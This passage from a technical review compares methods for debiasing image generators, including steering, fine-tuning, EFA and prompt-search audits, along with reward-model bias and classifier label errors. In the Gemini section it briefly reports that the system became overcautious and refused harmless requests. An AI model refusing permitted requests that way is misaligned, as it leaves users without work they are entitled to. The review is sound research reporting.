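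The FD of 0.049 reported for DiffLens on age can't have come from its published settings, which leave two-thirds of the images unchanged. About 95% of the people in the unedited images belong to one age group, so that group would keep at least 63% of the total, and FD could not fall below about 0.36.

The choice of occupations also affects the results. Li and colleagues reported that their vectors reduced the more common gender's share to an average of 58.5% over 36 occupations, far better than the 72% here. But nurses and receptionists were among the occupations where their vectors worked least well. Their results for doctors, nurses and receptionists average between 71% and 74%, so the method probably worked about equally well in both tests, which differ mainly in the occupations they include.

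All these figures come from an old generator. Zaleska and colleagues also steered ten layers in FLUX. Steering toward women raised their share from 61% to 98%, and steering toward men raised theirs from 39% to 95%. Choosing between the two directions at random for each image, with equal odds, would give an almost even split. But these images were already close to balance before steering, whereas the occupations in FairFlow's test of FLUX.1-dev started at about 96:4 and ended at 70:30.

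### What the fine-tuned model aimed for

Shen and colleagues train on batches of images from one prompt. A classifier estimates the probability that each image belongs to each group, pᵢ, and the method looks for the way of handing out target groups u that requires the least change overall:

σ* = argmin over σ of Σ ‖pᵢ − u_σ(i)‖

Suppose the classifier gives four pictures a probability of "man" of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.40, and the target is two men and two women. The assignment that requires the least total change turns the last two into women and leaves the others as men. In practice, the method averages over many random sets of targets and skips images whose assignment is uncertain. Other terms in the loss keep the faces realistic and the rest of the picture close to the original. The team trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others.

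Fine-tuning can target any distribution, but none of the models that Shen and colleagues describe targets equal age groups. Their model for gender and race has no age target. Another targets 75% of people under about 40 and 25% older, alongside balanced gender and race, and it produced 24.8% older people on average. Shi and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model handles age bias poorly, since its age FD of 0.746 is almost the same as the unedited generator's. That score measures distance from an equal age split, which the model was not trained to produce.

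Equal shares are also a doubtful target for age. Zaleska and colleagues define the three age groups as under 20, 20 to 59, and 60 or over. To score 0, a generator would have to make a third of its doctors and firefighters look like children or teenagers.

### Combined groups

A generator can balance gender and race separately and still be skewed. If half the people are men and half are Black, for example, every Black person might be a man. Shen and colleagues measure bias as the average difference between the shares of every pair of groups, for K groups:

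bias = 2/(K(K − 1)) · Σ |shareᵢ − shareⱼ|, summed over pairs i < j

Zero means balance, and the maximum, when everyone belongs to one group, is 2/K. They trained separate models to balance gender, race or all eight combinations of the two:

| Trained to balance | Gender bias (maximum 1) | Race bias (maximum 0.5) | Combined bias (maximum 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
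| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

Balancing gender alone hardly reduced the combined bias, and balancing race alone made the gender skew slightly worse. The model trained on combinations of gender and race did best, even when each attribute was measured separately. But it also reduced the share of older people from 20.2% to 14.7%. The team therefore applied its age target within each combination of gender and race. Otherwise, the model might have met all three targets by drawing young white women and old Black men.

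### Changes to the rest of the picture

*Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows how an edit can replace one stereotype with another. Given the prompt "face of successful man with his house", Stable Diffusion draws men from a narrow range of racial backgrounds. UCE and the vectors of Li and colleagues produced more Black and Indian men, but they also placed some groups in front of poorer or more dilapidated houses, a change that a count of racial groups would miss.

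Their own method, Entanglement-Free Attention (EFA), tries to confine the edit to the person. It adds the words for a randomly chosen group, such as "female person", to the cross-attention layers:

output = softmax([QKᵀ/√d, A(z)]) [V, V_group]

The brackets join the prompt's attention scores and values with those of the extra words. A small network, A, takes the unfinished image z as input and predicts how much each position should attend to the extra words. A mask, needed only during training, marks where the person is, and a penalty discourages attention to the extra words anywhere else. A second penalty discourages attention to the extra words when the person already belongs to the chosen group.

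Park and colleagues compared the methods in Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 36 occupations, using prompts that also named a setting, such as a nurse in a hospital. They measured gender skew with the deviation ratio (0 is balanced). Similarity is the cosine similarity between image features before and after the edit. The last three columns show how much each edit changed images generated from COCO-30K, a large set of everyday captions. They report FID against the unedited generator's images instead of real photographs, so a lower value means less change.

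| Edit | Gender skew | Similarity to original | Shift on everyday captions: gender edit | Race edit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | – | – | – | – |
| UCE | 0.49 | 0.747 | 7.73 | 3.61 | 4.73 |
| Fine-tuned text encoder | 0.56 | 0.857 | 1.09 | 2.75 | 2.85 |
| Vectors of Li and colleagues | 0.31 | 0.618 | 14.32 | 20.71 | 39.04 |
| EFA | 0.06 | 0.941 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

The bottleneck vectors balanced gender better than fine-tuning did, but shifted everyday images about 13 times as far with the gender edit and 14 times as far with both edits. They also changed images that had nothing to do with people. On nearly 15,000 captions for photographs without anyone in them, the shift was 15.78 for the gender vectors and 41.65 for gender and race together, probably because this method adds the same vector to every image, whatever it depicts. Switching the vectors off when the prompt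 doesn't call for a person could avoid much of this damage.

Fine-tuning looks much worse in the shared test, where its FID is 161 compared with 120 for the unedited generator. That test compared only pictures of the four occupations with the portraits in FFHQ, so it doesn't measure whether fine-tuning affects other images. A model can change its pictures of doctors considerably while leaving street scenes alone. FFHQ is also a biased reference for judging debiasing. Annotators labelled only about 4% of its people as Black, so raising the share of Black people to 25% moves the outputs away from FFHQ even if every face looks perfect.

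EFA's results suggest that bias can be greatly reduced without large changes elsewhere, though the comparison comes from EFA's own developers. In the same paper, the results for Concept Algebra, a competing method that edits the generator's noise estimates, depended heavily on the concepts it was given. With the general concept "person", it barely reduced the skew (0.69). When Park and colleagues used "female person" and "male person" instead, the skew fell to 0.02, lower than EFA's, but similarity fell from 0.839 to 0.752.

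High similarity isn't always desirable either. Shen and colleagues point out that representing other groups requires some visible changes. If a generator gives all its nurses the same uniform and hairstyle, an edit that changes only their facial features may produce men who look out of place.

### When the prompt rules out diversity

Google's Gemini became the best-known case of an image generator adding diversity where it did not belong. In February 2024 Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people, after users shared pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in German Second World War uniforms and of America's founders as people of colour. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for cases where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become more cautious than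 intended and refused some harmless requests. Google began restoring the feature that August with a newer image model.

A method that assigns groups at random would have the same problem as Gemini, though nothing in Google's account suggests that Gemini edited latent directions. A prompt for a German soldier in 1943 doesn't state a race, but the historical setting makes some images wrong. Most benchmarks can't detect this failure because they contain only modern occupations and treat equal shares as ideal. For example, a set of images of eighteenth-century American presidents would get a perfect gender FD of 0 if half of them showed women, even though all of those presidents were men.

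The system has to recognise facts that the prompt only implies, so checking for words such as "male" or "Asian" would not be enough. FairImagen left the Pope mostly male, but the weakness behind that result also leaves some modern stereotypes in place. A language model could judge each request before steering begins, although it would add its own errors and associations.

### New prompts

Even small changes in wording can reduce the benefit of debiasing. On prompts that match the training template, such as "a photo of the face of a doctor, a person", the model fine-tuned for gender and race reduced the more common gender's average share from 84% to 58%. On 40 captions from the web, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting", it reduced the share only from 80% to 66%. Race bias fell by 79% on the template prompts but by only 23% on the web captions. Park and colleagues tested the model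 fine-tuned for gender alone on shorter prompts without "the face of", and the more common gender still made up about 74% of the images, or 78% when the prompt also named a setting.

Plitsis and colleagues looked for weaknesses more systematically with their probe-guided method, Bias-Guided Prompt Search. A language model writes a prompt one token at a time, and at each step the search keeps the versions with the highest combined score:

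J(s) = log P(s) + λ · log P(man | s)

P(s) is the language model's probability for the prompt s, which keeps the text natural. P(man | s) comes from probes on Stable Diffusion's bottleneck, averaged over ten starting noises. A larger λ gives more weight to the bias. The team tested the unedited generator, a fine-tuned version and DiffLens, and discarded prompts that revealed the person's gender. The table gives the share of men in the resulting images when the search used λ = 100.

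| Source of the prompts | Unedited | Fine-tuned | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test occupations of Shen and colleagues | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Language model, neutral request | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Language model, told to favour men subtly | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| Bias-Guided Prompt Search | 91% | 76% | 67% |

Both debiased models were less skewed than the original but still vulnerable. For the fine-tuned model, the search exposed little more bias than prompts from a language model simply asked to write biased ones, given margins of error of about five percentage points. DiffLens showed a clear male skew only when the search was used.

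Some of this reflects the prompts rather than hidden bias, because a prompt can hint at gender without naming it. In the paper's examples, one prompt found by the search describes an engineer in a red dress with a pearl, and another includes "her patient's well-being" despite the filter. The team had to discard 22% of the searched prompts for the fine-tuned model and 10% of those for DiffLens.

Racial balance worsened even without such a search. When a language model wrote the prompts without being told to bias them, the share of white people in the fine-tuned model's images rose from 28% to 48%, and the share of Black people fell from 23% to 13%. A user who writes in full sentences instead of the training template may therefore lose much of the benefit.

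One remedy is to train on a wider range of prompts. Plitsis and colleagues trained the fine-tuned model for another 2,000 steps on prompts from their search. A new search then produced 47% men, compared with 71% when the extra training used ordinary occupation prompts.

### Opposite stereotypes in pooled scores

The unedited generator's output was close to balanced overall, at 53% men (first row of the table), because male-dominated occupations cancelled out female-dominated ones, as in the toy example of CEOs and nurses. When Shen and colleagues measured the same kind of prompts one occupation at a time, the more common gender averaged 84%.

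Pooling occupations never overstates their average skew, so DiffLens's 31% men over these occupations means the average occupation was at least 19 points from an even split, or a gender FD of at least 0.27. Its FD on the four occupations in the shared test was 0.046. Plitsis and colleagues interpret the shortage of men as overcorrection. Their test used a different classifier and may have used different settings, but a sixfold difference suggests that DiffLens's good score in the shared test doesn't carry over to a broader list of jobs.

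FD ignores the direction of a split, so it would be the same for a generator that drew 70% men for every occupation and one that drew 70% men for half of them and 70% women for the rest. The first generator is skewed toward men overall, while the second has learned occupational stereotypes. To tell them apart, a study has to report the percentages of men and women for each occupation.

### Reward models after the generator

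Many image systems score their pictures with a reward model, a network trained to predict how much people will like an image or how well it matches the prompt. Developers use these scores to train generators, adjust the starting noise or choose the best of several pictures. A biased reward model could undo balanced steering. For example, suppose a generator draws men and women equally often, but the reward model always scores men slightly higher. If the system makes four pictures and keeps the highest-scoring one, it outputs a woman only when all four show women, so about 94% of the final images show men.

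Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested several widely used reward models by letting them adjust the starting noise ε in three fast generators. Each step moves the noise in the direction that raises the reward R for the generated image G(ε, p):

ε ← ε + η · ∇[K(ε) + λ · R(G(ε, p), p)]

Here p is the prompt, η is the step size and λ sets the weight of the reward. The term K keeps the noise within its normal range. The generator's weights stay the same, so any change in the person comes from the search for a higher score.

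To study shifts in race and gender, the team started with images of people in known groups and used prompts that named neither attribute. After optimisation with either of two reward models, ImageReward or HPS, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the images of Black people as white. Of the images first labelled as women, more than 39% changed to men with ImageReward and 26% with CLIP. Pictures of women also tended to receive higher scores in occupations that employ more women in the United States.

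Another reward model, PickScore, sexualised the people in the images. In a test with prompts that named a race and gender, it raised the share of images that a classifier marked as sexual or otherwise unsafe by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

Abdel Magid and colleagues used ordinary generators, not debiased ones, so it is still unknown how much of a debiasing edit would survive this optimisation. Steering might resist changes to the starting noise because it keeps acting during generation, but it offers no protection if a system discards the pictures with lower scores. Each group's share matters in the pictures a user finally sees, but the studies of latent edits measure it before any such filter.

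### Errors in the labels

Classifiers supply nearly all the figures above, and their mistakes are often as large as the differences between methods. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a share a of the men and a share b of the women. If the true share of men is p, the classifier reports

q = a · p + (1 − b) · (1 − p)

With a = 0.98 and b = 0.90, a perfectly balanced generator appears to produce 54% men, for an FD of 0.057. That would be enough to change the order of the best three methods in the shared test. Solving for p corrects the estimate:

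p = (q − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

If the measured split were 50:50, the true share of men would then be only 45%. In 2023 Christopher Teo, Milad Abdollahzadeh and Ngai-Man Cheung used this idea to build CLEAM, a correction based on a statistical model of the classifier's errors. They found that fairness measurements could have considerable errors even with highly accurate classifiers.

Such a correction assumes that the classifier is as accurate on edited images as on the images used to check it. Shen and colleagues found a case where this may not hold. When they fine-tuned the U-Net instead of the text encoder, the gender bias was about the same (0.22 against 0.23) and the images stayed much closer to the originals (a CLIP-I of 0.90 against 0.77). But some faces that the classifier labelled as one gender looked like the other to people, because the U-Net had learned to change small details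 that affect the classifier more than they affect a human viewer. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the text encoder or the prompt.

The risk is greatest when the same classifier helps build an edit and then measures its results, as FairFace does for DiffLens in the portrait model P2. A different classifier reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because two classifiers trained on the same photographs can make the same mistakes. Park and colleagues use CLIP to label the people in their images, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 also uses CLIP to encode the words that EFA adds. Having people label a sample of the images from before and after each edit would provide a partly independent check.

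A generator that drew only androgynous faces could have a gender FD of 0, because Shi and colleagues calculate FD from the classifier's probabilities. Shen and colleagues noticed more faces that blend male and female features when they debiased occupations, sports and other kinds of prompt at once. Reporting how many faces the classifier gives near-even gender probabilities would show whether a set of images contains a mix of men and women or only androgynous people.

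Some errors come from the categories themselves. Shen and colleagues started from FairFace's racial categories, but merged white, Middle Eastern and Latino people into one group because their classifiers had trouble telling some of the categories apart. They aimed for 25% in the merged group, a target a generator could meet without drawing any Middle Eastern people. The shared test has no category for Middle Eastern or Latino people, so a model that met its own racial target exactly might still look unbalanced on that test. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not improve the representation of non-binary or mixed-race people, and that relying on face classifiers may marginalise people whose features are unusual for their group.
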